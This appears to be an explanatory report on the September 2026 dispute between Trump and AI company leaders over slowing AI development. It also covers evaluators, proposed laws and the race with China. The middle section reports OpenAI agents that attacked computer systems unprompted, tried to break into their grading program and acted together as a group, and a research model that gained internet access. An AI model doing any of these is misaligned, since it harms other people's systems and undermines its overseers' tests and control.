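# Trump's "negative forces" remark and the dispute over AI warnings in September 2026

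## What Trump said in Ireland and what had happened that week

On 13 September 2026, reporters at Donald Trump's golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked the US president whether the artificial intelligence (AI) industry should slow down or face more regulation. Trump answered that the United States was leading China in AI and should stay ahead, and that "negative forces" were bringing up things that "won't happen". The day before, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of two rival companies had agreed with him. Earlier that week, a researcher had left Anthropic, warning that AI could wipe out humanity. Trump's remark put him at odds with some of the people who build AI over whether the dangers they describe are real, whether slowing down would help China, whether the government already has the control it needs, and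 whether the opposition to AI is an organised campaign or a widely shared worry.

### The exchange at Doonbeg

Trump went to Doonbeg, in County Clare on Ireland's Atlantic coast, for the Irish Open, a golf tournament on his own course. Weissert had reported the trip three weeks earlier in *Trump ripped Obama for flying long distances to play golf* (2026). On the Saturday, Trump met the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, in Dublin. On the Sunday, he was due to watch the final round and present the trophy, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to join Donald Trump at Doonbeg for Irish Open* (2026). He had just seen a golfer tee off when he took the question about AI from reporters, as Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) for the Associated Press (AP).

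Trump began by saying, "We're leading China in AI." He called the United States the most sophisticated country in the world and added, "frankly I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." He then turned to regulation, saying, "We could put guardrails. We can do this and that." ("Guardrails" is a loose word for any rule or technical limit meant to keep AI safe, and speakers in this dispute mean quite different things by it.) The remark that made the headlines came next. He said "a lot of very negative forces" were raising the matter who "shouldn't be bringing it up", and "they're bringing up things that won't happen." These quotations are from the Reuters report published by CP24 as *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). The AP report also quotes him returning to his opening theme: "But whoever wins with AI wins."

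Chinese President Xi Jinping was due at the White House later that month, and the AP expected AI to come up.

The news agencies quoted Trump in slightly different words, but the differences don't change the sense. Reuters has "very negative forces", while the AP and Agence France-Presse (AFP) have "negative forces". AFP's wording appears unchanged in Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Slams Artificial Intelligence Critics As 'Negative Forces'* (2026). Reuters has "We could put guardrails", while the AP has "We can". The AP also prints an ellipsis just before "shouldn't be bringing it up", but the other two agencies don't. The New Indian Express' *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as ‘negative’ forces* (2026) ran AFP copy with the word "forces" outside the quotation marks, apparently by mistake, since all three agencies quote Trump as saying it.

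No official transcript or full recording of Trump's remarks at Doonbeg seems to be publicly available, so the news agencies' quotations are the best record of his wording. The American Presidency Project, an online archive of presidential documents, explained in a note to Trump's *Remarks in an Exchange with Reporters on Arrival in Farmingdale, New York* (2025) that this White House, unlike earlier ones, does not distribute transcripts. The government's compilation publishes them about six weeks after the event.

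The summaries around those quotations go further than the quotations themselves. Superville and Tang wrote that Trump acknowledged the need for some regulation and thought winning the race would itself help address the risks. He may well have said more than the agencies quoted, but in the quoted remarks he granted only that guardrails are possible, not that they are needed, and he did not link victory to safety. He gave no details of any rule and did not list the things that "won't happen". The missing list matters for judging whether he was right, because a person could dismiss human extinction and still expect mass unemployment or a wave of AI-run cyberattacks.

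### The people and the terms

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier AI companies, meaning they build the most capable AI models. A model is a program that gets its abilities from training on very large amounts of data rather than from programmers writing out its behaviour line by line.

Amodei, whose company makes the Claude models, is an unlikely opponent of AI. He began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he expected it to speed up the search for treatments, he recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which he published on the eve of the Doonbeg remarks, starts from the belief that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Elon Musk owns another developer, xAI. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic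 working on pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns general patterns from large amounts of text and other data. Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, which designs the chips that many AI companies use to train and run their models, so he has a large stake in how fast they build.

According to a Reuters report carried by CP24, Trump's second administration has largely embraced AI firms, and their leaders have supported his initiatives. Anthropic was in a more awkward position because the Pentagon had warned earlier in the year of risks from the company's model.

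The warnings rely partly on the idea of an AI agent, which is a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's answer, but an agent takes actions itself, so its errors can include deleting files or sending messages as well as giving bad advice.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers can see what a model does during training and reward the behaviour they like, but cannot directly read what goals it has learned. In one of the interviews quoted by Superville and Tang, Coxon said the companies were building a mind "without understanding what it wants".

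Recursive self-improvement means AI doing a growing share of the work of building the next AI, so that each advance helps produce the next. Part of this is already happening. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, though four years earlier they could hardly write one sensible line. Building a new model also involves choosing which experiments to run and working out what the results mean, and in the strong form of recursive self-improvement, AI does that too.

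Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Coxon accused both his former employers of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The phrase combines self-improvement and superintelligence because those who are worried believe the first leads to the second. They fear that such a system could arrive before anyone knows how to align it.

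### From 8 to 14 September

- Tuesday 8 September: Coxon resigns from Anthropic and leaves the industry. The people building AI, he writes on the social network X, believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".
- Saturday 12 September: Amodei publishes his essay, which calls for "pacing", his word for slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Altman and Musk say they agree.
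- Sunday 13 September: Coxon appears on American television to ask for international coordination. Trump makes his remarks at Doonbeg.
- Monday 14 September: Trump's side carries the argument on in social media posts.

Two Anthropic researchers warned that week that rapidly advancing AI could lead to human extinction, according to CP24, which named only Coxon.

The AFP report in The New Indian Express says Coxon's resignation "prompted" Amodei's call. The timing fits, but the same article gives reasons for doubt: Anthropic had already called in June for a slowdown or suspension of AI development, and Altman had said in late July that developers might have to slow down voluntarily. Amodei's own explanation is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer. The resignation probably affected the timing of the essay, and how many people noticed it, more than its content.

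By Sunday politicians in Washington were also discussing the subject, and Trump's allies were less dismissive than he was. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said he expected administration officials to meet that week to discuss next steps, and thought the president would want to hear from members of Congress. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted industry leaders to hold "one big meeting". He accepted the need for "some guardrails, some safety measures", but shared Trump's worry about losing the lead to China and said nobody needed to panic. Hakeem Jeffries, the top Democrat in the House, wanted action to slow AI development and cited the chief executives in support. Superville and Tang, who collected these statements, note that neither Johnson nor Jeffries specified what Congress might do.

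### Whom Trump may have meant

Trump did not name anyone. Neither the AP nor Reuters reports a follow-up question about whom he meant, so any identification is an inference from the setting.

Trump's phrase "bringing up things that won't happen" fits the researchers best, because the obvious example that week was the end of the human race, which Coxon and a colleague had put in the news. But "a lot of" forces is an odd way to describe two people. The phrase could also include AI company staff more widely, since over 1,000 of them had signed a petition to the US government, according to The New Indian Express. Amodei was one of the signatories.

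The reporter's question suggests that Trump meant the chief executives by "negative forces". It was about slowing down, and it came one day after Amodei had proposed that, with support from Altman and Musk. IrishCentral's *Donald Trump dismisses rising AI threats as "things that won’t happen"* (2026) sets the remark against Amodei's fear that AI might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. However, the journalist made that connection, and Trump did not mention Amodei in any of the quotations. The label would also have been strange for Altman and Musk, who lead companies that Trump wants to see beat China. It is easier to imagine him applying it to Amodei, who writes that Anthropic's warnings and support for regulation have drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (companies shaping their own industry's rules to serve themselves).

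In a social media post, David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, challenged Amodei and the other chief executives to stop building superintelligence if they did not want it built. The post shows that someone close to the president was criticizing the executives, but it is weak evidence of what Trump meant, because Sacks was making a different point. He told the executives to act on their fears and did not say whether those fears were sound.

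Trump may also have meant the opponents of data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. "Forces" sounds more like a political movement than a handful of engineers, and by September 2026 there was a movement against data centres. Americans in both parties were complaining about lost farmland, strained water supplies and rising electricity bills, and many communities were trying to block new sites. Trump had kept backing data centres while politicians from both parties backed away. The Democrats were also preparing to use AI against him, and the week before, Barack Obama had urged them to make it a campaign issue, with a plan for safety and for lost jobs. Still, nobody at Doonbeg had asked about data centres, and Trump's complaint that people bring up "things that won't happen" fits predictions about superintelligence much better than protests over electricity bills that were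 already rising.

Trump probably meant the researchers and executives who were calling for a slowdown because they thought AI was dangerous, without distinguishing among them. AFP also interpreted the remark as an attack on critics who had warned companies to slow down. We can't tell from what he said whether he also had Democrats or local protesters in mind. The AP contrasted his phrase with the fact that pioneers of the industry had raised the same concerns.

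## The case for slowing AI development

Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Dario Amodei all called for slower AI development in September 2026. They thought AI was becoming powerful faster than anyone was learning to make it safe, but they wanted different things. Coxon had given up on the AI companies. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, shared Coxon's fear but kept his job. Amodei wanted to keep building AI, but more slowly.

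### Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and had worked on pretraining, the process that makes each new model more capable. On 8 September he wrote on X that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly", and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". He warned that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

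According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He believed the companies cared more about beating each other. In his account, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make a decision like this alone.

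If he was right, persuading one company to stop would achieve little, because the others would carry on. That is presumably why he went on television to ask for international coordination, rather than just for Anthropic to stop. By the same reasoning, someone can fear AI and still build it. But this explanation also suits a company that cares only about money, and an outsider would struggle to tell the difference. One useful test is whether the company supports rules that would bind itself as well as its rivals.

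Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he claimed that his colleagues believed this too. He said this was "not a marketing stunt", and that many executives and senior researchers spoke more mildly to the press than in private. He was in a good position to know after three years at the two companies, but outsiders could check his claim only if some of those colleagues spoke up.

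### What Hubinger confirmed

Hubinger did so 83 minutes later, according to the post times reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). "Jacob is correct here," he wrote. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but that it still had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not obviously heading towards one.

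Reuters referred to two Anthropic researchers but named only Coxon. The second is almost certainly Hubinger. Fortune mentions two current employees who agreed with Coxon but names neither. Hubinger fits that description too, and the other employee remains unidentified.

Hubinger agreed with Coxon only in part. He was replying to Coxon's post about what AI researchers believe, not to the one accusing the companies of irresponsibility, and his remark that Anthropic was trying its best goes against that accusation. He also used a longer time frame, giving a figure for the next ten years, while Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, roughly four years away. Hubinger's reply therefore strongly supports Coxon's claim that the fear is sincere, but only weakly supports his claim that the companies are reckless.

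The reply is also only limited evidence about the danger itself. Hubinger offered the 10% as a personal estimate and showed no calculation. Mok objects that such percentages are subjective, and that even the best experts can offer little else. That's a fair complaint, but the case for caution doesn't depend on the number being accurate. If it were ten times too high, the chance of human extinction would still be about one in a hundred. Hubinger, who is in charge of alignment science at a leading AI company, also said that the company did not have a plan for aligning superintelligence. That statement is harder to dismiss because it describes the state of his own work.

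### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei had called AI an existential risk as early as January 2026. At the time, though, he thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would continue if democracies slowed, as Puel recalled in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026). By 12 September, he was arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, though he wrote that "progress will still seem fast."

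One of Amodei's two reasons for slowing AI development is recursive self-improvement, which he considers the main cause of the recent speed-up in AI. He thinks it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems, and that companies should pursue it very carefully, "if at all".

Amodei's other reason is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. They also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei was alarmed that individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. He acknowledges that the incident is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he argues that the agents' behaviour was already bad enough for a catastrophe and that only their limited abilities prevented one. He does not treat it as one company's failure, because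 milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He wants every frontier AI company to act as though this one had happened to it.

Amodei's forecast combines the two reasons. He worries that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a similar group of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one attacker's control. He thinks this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with worse to follow as AI became more powerful. The forecast assumes that agents become much more capable while remaining about as misaligned as OpenAI's were. It is also much narrower than Coxon's warning, since such a botnet would be a disaster but would not in itself kill everyone.

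Many people had wanted to slow AI down long before this. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of new technologies, published an open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei thinks that made little sense then, because nobody could have answered the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or do much deception or hacking. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show these behaviours, so researchers can examine what goes wrong and test ways to prevent it. He believes this research could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave researchers even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

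This is a good argument about laboratory research, but it has the awkward implication that companies had to build models capable of deceiving people before they could usefully study how to stop the deception. Extra time also has uses beyond alignment research. Amodei himself says a slower pace would give society longer to debate how to use AI, and a pause in 2023 would have done that too.

Amodei proposes pacing AI development rather than pausing it. Companies would keep training models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had taken enough time over safety. Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, backed Coxon and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing was both infeasible and undesirable, citing the benefits of AI and the danger of authoritarian states building it first. He added that Anthropic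 would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Amodei's three steps

The September essay sets out a three-step plan: embedded evaluators, coordination among democracies and global coordination. Amodei says the steps do not have to happen strictly in that order.

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor who works inside an AI company with much the same access as an employee. Amodei's example is METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how they might cause harm. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and report incidents. They would help assess the training process as well as the finished model, because bad behaviour can arise long before a model is ready for release. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and unilaterally,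 and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other frontier companies.

Under the plan, evaluators would check whether companies keep their promises to slow down, though their presence alone would not slow development. A company that agrees to slow down takes a large risk if its rivals might secretly carry on, and their public statements offer little reassurance. An evaluator working inside a rival company, with access to its training runs, could tell whether it was keeping its word.

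Coordination among democracies is the part that would limit speed. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves, so some kinds of agreement raise legal problems, and Amodei says these would need government support.

The plan leaves global coordination to governments. The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. When Amodei summarised the plan in November, he named China and said the United States should keep its export controls in place. He also welcomed a hotline that the White House had since set up with China for reporting AI incidents.

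The one step Anthropic took in September was therefore the one that slowed it down the least. Puel thought this was the first time an AI company had committed to measures without waiting for others, but called the measures modest.

### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed

Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a Saturday, and the heads of his main rivals responded the same day. Mok reproduces the posts and a timeline from the news site Axios.

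Elon Musk replied about an hour later, writing only "Dario is right" above Amodei's announcement of the essay. In that announcement, Amodei said the industry should slow down and mentioned the three-part plan, so Musk was plausibly agreeing with both. But Musk made no promise about his own AI company, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Axios treated the post as a surprise because he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but he had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, as Grech pointed out in *Dario Is Right* (2026).

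Sam Altman replied at 12:30 p.m. and went further. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, adding that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and promised that "we will do the same". *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes the post at length. Altman did not mention coordination between companies or countries, and he gave no figure for how much anyone should slow down.

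Altman had been moving in this direction since at least his remark in late July about a voluntary slowdown. The day before the essay, he told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year, because it had too much safety work to do and would do that work better as a private company. That interview is better evidence of his view than a reply to a rival's post, since it came first and concerned a decision with money at stake.

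Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, joined in that evening. He wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed working through, and he drew attention to a proposal for an industry-wide standards body. His support meant that senior figures at all three leading AI companies had now agreed on the direction. None of the replies endorsed Amodei's forecast about the internet.

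Altman's promise is also an example of what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and the others feel pressure to copy it. In this case, that took two and a half hours. Amodei says the pressure usually comes through hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon become more interested in the practice.

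Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, likes the hiring tactic but doubts the strategy behind it. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic also races towards superintelligence to lead on safety, and so drives its rivals to race as well. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and that a company can set an example without being in the lead, though he thinks a leader's example works better. The strategy makes sense only if the safety practices that spread are good enough to outweigh the extra speed, and Mowshowitz thinks they are "woefully inadequate".

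### What the companies have done since

Critics soon pointed out that agreeing on a Saturday afternoon required no sacrifice. David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, noted that Amodei was very worried but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", the company's first public sale of shares. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf also attacked the comparison with banks, arguing that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company cannot impose such penalties.

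Anthropic did go public in November, so Karpf was right about the shares. But both companies have taken steps that go beyond words.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that it did this after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The pause shows that OpenAI will halt its most important work when something goes wrong. It is weaker evidence of pacing, because Amodei proposes slowing down before an incident forces a company to.

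Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators in October. It gave six METR staff employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company cannot veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's terms, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), let it redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, described the arrangement as "at least some form of embedded evaluators". It deserves little more credit than that until the assessors have published unwelcome findings. These arrangements answer the complaint that the companies would never let outsiders in, but not Karpf's point about penalties, since none of the evaluators can fine a company or stop a training run.

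On 30 November, Amodei published his second essay and announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November until January at the earliest. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company wanted to deal with safety and security concerns first. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. "A six-week delay is very substantial," he wrote, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

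In six weeks, Anthropic could lose a good part of any lead it has, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks is far less than the extra year or two that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the danger.

*AI*, a newsletter post about the essay (Parekh, 2026), describes the other measures. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from making models more capable to alignment, security and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior people. This may slow the company more than the delay does, because skilled researchers are hard to replace. Anthropic also says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which helps prevent theft but doesn't slow development.

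Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pause will last until the company improves the filters that detect misuse. The pause protects the public from people who would use a new model to cause harm, but it does little about recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model in its own research.

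These steps do require some sacrifice from Anthropic, although investors seemed untroubled, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. Amodei calls the steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so a company under pressure from a faster rival could easily drop them, which is a good reason to want a law.

### The law that Amodei wants

The second essay sets out five principles for legislation. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. According to Parekh, a company would face these requirements:

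- It would have to assess the risks whenever it started to train a frontier model or to use one internally, instead of waiting until release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- Its models would have to pass tests by the government or by licensed outside organisations, which could block both releases and internal training.
- It would have to admit embedded evaluators with employee-like access.
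- It would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help improve the next one.
- It could not train or deploy a model above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

The power to block training is the clearest answer to Karpf, because it would let the government enforce the testing. It also meets the standard that Coxon's argument suggests, since Amodei is asking for rules that would bind his own company. A sceptic could reply that expensive rules hurt small companies more than large ones. Limiting the law to companies at the frontier only partly answers that objection, because a newcomer that caught up would face the same costs.

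Amodei also rejected two concessions that a company seeking lenient rules might have wanted. He thinks a federal law should mostly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and he says that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits when its carelessness causes harm. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with Amodei about a great deal, strongly supports him on both points.

The waiting period is the newest of the five ideas and the most direct attempt to control recursive self-improvement. It sets a minimum length for each round of self-improvement, however fast the AI works. Amodei proposes a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, which would limit a company to four to six rounds a year even if training took no time.

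Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Staff can still use it for safety and security work, which gives those teams a two-week head start. Amodei said the wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). A 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 rounds a year, so it would do little to contain a very fast loop. Anthropic probably holds itself to a shorter wait than it wants the law to require for the reason Coxon gave when he resigned. A company that waited 90 days alone might lose its lead to a rival that didn't wait.

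## The case Trump and his allies make against the warnings

Trump thinks a country that slows down alone risks losing its lead, just as a company does. At Doonbeg, he mentioned China first. The next day, Monday 14 September, he expanded on that answer in a series of Truth Social posts and in a phone call to Jensen Huang that a conference audience could hear. Vice President JD Vance also took reporters' questions that morning.

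Trump and his allies have made five arguments. They say that the predicted disasters are speculation, that the United States must stay ahead of China, that the government can already control AI companies, that AI is worth too much to slow down, and that the people asking for rules have bad motives. They have given reasons for only some of these claims.

### The posts of 14 September

Trump posted about AI seven times in almost ten hours, by the count of Reese (2026), in *Donald Trump’s High IQ Hoax*. Reese writes a newsletter that is fiercely hostile to Trump, but news reports support the order of events. The AP had quoted the first two posts by 12:22 p.m., and the left-leaning news site Raw Story had quoted three later ones by 5:22 p.m. Reese gives times for six of the seven:

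- 9:58 a.m.: Trump writes that AI needs no control except "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He claims "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" and says a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleases only China. His administration, he adds, has already stopped AI "people" from misbehaving. He names Amodei, who he says is now posing as a "perfect little angel".
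- 11:23 a.m.: He says people are worried about AI only because the United States leads every other country "by a lot". "Don't kill the Golden Goose!"
- 1:33 p.m.: He calls AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a hoax, and says the same of his two impeachments.
- 4:30 p.m.: He calls AI's critics "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and says it will soon come out that they work for people who do not have America's interests at heart.
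- 4:34 p.m.: "I am the Hoax Buster," he writes. He mocks the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities" and finds it wilder than the "RUSSIA, RUSSIA, RUSSIA HOAX", his name for the allegation that his 2016 campaign worked with Russia.
- 4:53 p.m.: He repeats that an AI takeover is a hoax, blames "Radical Left Dumocrats" and hopes the voters "have seen the light".

The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) has the fullest text of the first post. The second is in Boak's AP report, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), and the last three are in Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026).

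The timing of two other remarks is less clear. In one, Trump asked when "in the History of Business" the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. A later version of the AP story, ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), includes the quotation but gives no time. In the other, he promised that "brilliantly run Destructive Forces" would not stop AI and data centres while he was president. Reese puts this remark in the afternoon, whereas TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026) puts it before the post about Amodei.

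"Destructive Forces" sounds a lot like the "negative forces" of the day before, and the posts make it clearer whom Trump had come to blame. By Monday evening he had named Amodei, blamed Democrats, and treated opposition to data centres as part of the same conspiracy as the warnings about AI. He was no longer distinguishing engineers who fear extinction from farmers who object to a building. The posts don't prove that he had all of these people in mind on Sunday, since he may have widened the target overnight.

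### A strong president and existing law

One can make a serious argument from the first post, though it sounds like a boast. Congress would have to write rules for AI before anyone knew which dangers would matter, and the technology could soon make them outdated, whereas a president can act within days. Trump's example was Anthropic, and Boak notes that the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. A week later Trump added that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to".

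Trump never said which powers he meant, though, or what he had stopped Amodei from doing. His judgement would also be a guardrail only until his term ends in January 2029, and both Coxon's warning and Hubinger's estimate cover years after that. A president can guard only against dangers he believes in, and Trump had dismissed this one as a hoax by early afternoon.

The two posts can be partly reconciled. Trump may accept that AI companies can break the law or help America's enemies, but deny that AI itself could take over. He could then fairly take credit for stopping companies from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. But his 1:33 p.m. post went beyond takeover to "all other things bad", which leaves very little to use the powers against.

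### The call to Jensen Huang

Trump called Huang while Huang was giving an interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, a conference named after a technology podcast that David Sacks co-hosts. Huang put him on speakerphone. Trump told him that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax," according to Scribner (2026), *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*.

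Trump was a little more careful about alleging a conspiracy than he had been that morning. He said the pushback against AI helped people who did not want it to happen, and "that could be political people. It could also be China." He also criticised states that refuse permits for data centres, which he said make places wealthy, and called AI "the oil of the next 20, 25 years" and "bigger than the internet". Huang told Trump that he had seen through the complexities of the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

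Huang's remarks at the summit were more moderate. He rejected predictions that AI could end the world as "not grounded in science", but he also said that Coxon had shown "great courage" and that organisations should take whistleblowers seriously. That praise is inconsistent with calling the warnings a hoax, because a hoax is a deliberate deception. Huang evidently thinks Coxon is sincere but mistaken. This is much easier to defend than Trump's position, because Hubinger had already confirmed that people at Anthropic believe what they say.

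Huang also thought the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. He is right that the two often go together. A company cannot easily sell an AI agent that breaks into other people's computers, so some safety work pays for itself. His argument is stronger against Bernie Sanders, who wants to pause development altogether, than against Amodei, who wants to continue more slowly. But companies sometimes do have to choose, as when Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on safety and security.

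Huang said that a company should slow down or stop for a while if its leaders feel it is "out of control". OpenAI did roughly this less than a week later, when it paused its most advanced training. Huang therefore agrees with Amodei that slowing down can be responsible, but they differ over who should decide. Huang would leave the decision to each company, the arrangement that Coxon thinks has failed.

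Huang heads Nvidia and profits when AI companies build fast, so he had a strong incentive to dismiss fears of disaster. His remarks still deserve attention, but his praise for Coxon and his suggestion that some companies might need to pause are better evidence of what he thinks, because he had no such incentive to offer them.

### Failed predictions of doom

On 21 September Trump gave his fullest explanation of why he did not believe the warnings. He wrote that people who had once said "We'll all be dead in twelve years because of Global Warming" were now saying that AI would kill everyone. The post, which Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) quotes at length, contains an argument, unlike most of the posts a week earlier.

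The case against the warnings could be fairly good. People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. A government that had stopped an industry each time would have made its citizens much poorer for nothing. Forecasters of human extinction also have no past cases to rely on, so they have to use reasoning and personal estimates, such as Hubinger's figure of more than 10%. Huang presumably meant something similar when he said that the predictions were not grounded in science, though he did not explain what scientific grounds would look like. A president could reasonably ask for better evidence than this before giving up economic growth.

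Trump offered no evidence that the same people had made both the climate and AI predictions, and the leading figures in this dispute are heads of AI companies, not climate campaigners. The line about twelve years probably comes from the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who said in January 2019 that the world would end in twelve years if nobody addressed climate change. Those twelve years run until 2031, so her prediction has not yet failed. Trump also claimed that the planet had been cooling, which NASA, an agency of his own administration, denies.

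Even a longer list of failed predictions would not fully support the argument. All past predictions of human extinction have failed, because nobody would be alive to review them if one had come true. Those failures are a good reason to distrust people who make such predictions confidently, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a particular new technology is dangerous, which depends on what the technology can do.

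The argument also targets predictions of extinction, which not everyone who wanted AI to slow down had made. Amodei based his botnet forecast on an incident that had already happened, and anyone will be able to check the forecast by September 2027. Trump did not discuss that forecast in any of these statements.

### The race with China

Trump has mostly asserted this argument. On 14 September he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", almost exactly what he had said at Doonbeg. He did not explain what winning would mean, or how long the United States could delay without losing.

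Sacks had made a more careful version of the argument in January at the World Economic Forum in Davos, when he was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He called the belief that unrestrained AI would end in disaster a "self-inflicted injury" for the United States. He cited Stanford University research in which 83% of people surveyed in China thought AI did more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. He feared that American pessimism would lead to "1,200 different AI laws in the states" and that, as a result, the country "could lose the AI race". These remarks are in Bove (2026), *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*.

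This at least describes how fear of AI could put the country behind. A company that had to study and obey dozens of conflicting state laws would lose time without necessarily making anything safer. But a single national standard for a handful of frontier companies would not create that problem, although Amodei's proposal to let states go further would leave some of it in place. The survey is weaker evidence because it measures how people feel about AI, not how quickly their country develops it.

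Vance also cited the race with China, but as one consideration among several. He told reporters that the administration wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China. He also said that Congress and the White House should agree on the rules, which is far from claiming that none are needed. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) notes that he did not explicitly endorse a pause.

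Trump's boast that the United States leads "by a lot" is in some tension with the race argument. If the lead is that large, American companies could give up some of it to work on safety. The race argument is strongest if the lead is smaller than Trump says, and Bove reported in January that China was rapidly closing the gap.

He also said that only China was happy about the opposition to AI. But TechSpot reported that China's Foreign Ministry publicly dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe that same week, which would be surprising if the Chinese government welcomed those fears.

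### Are the companies asking for a favour?

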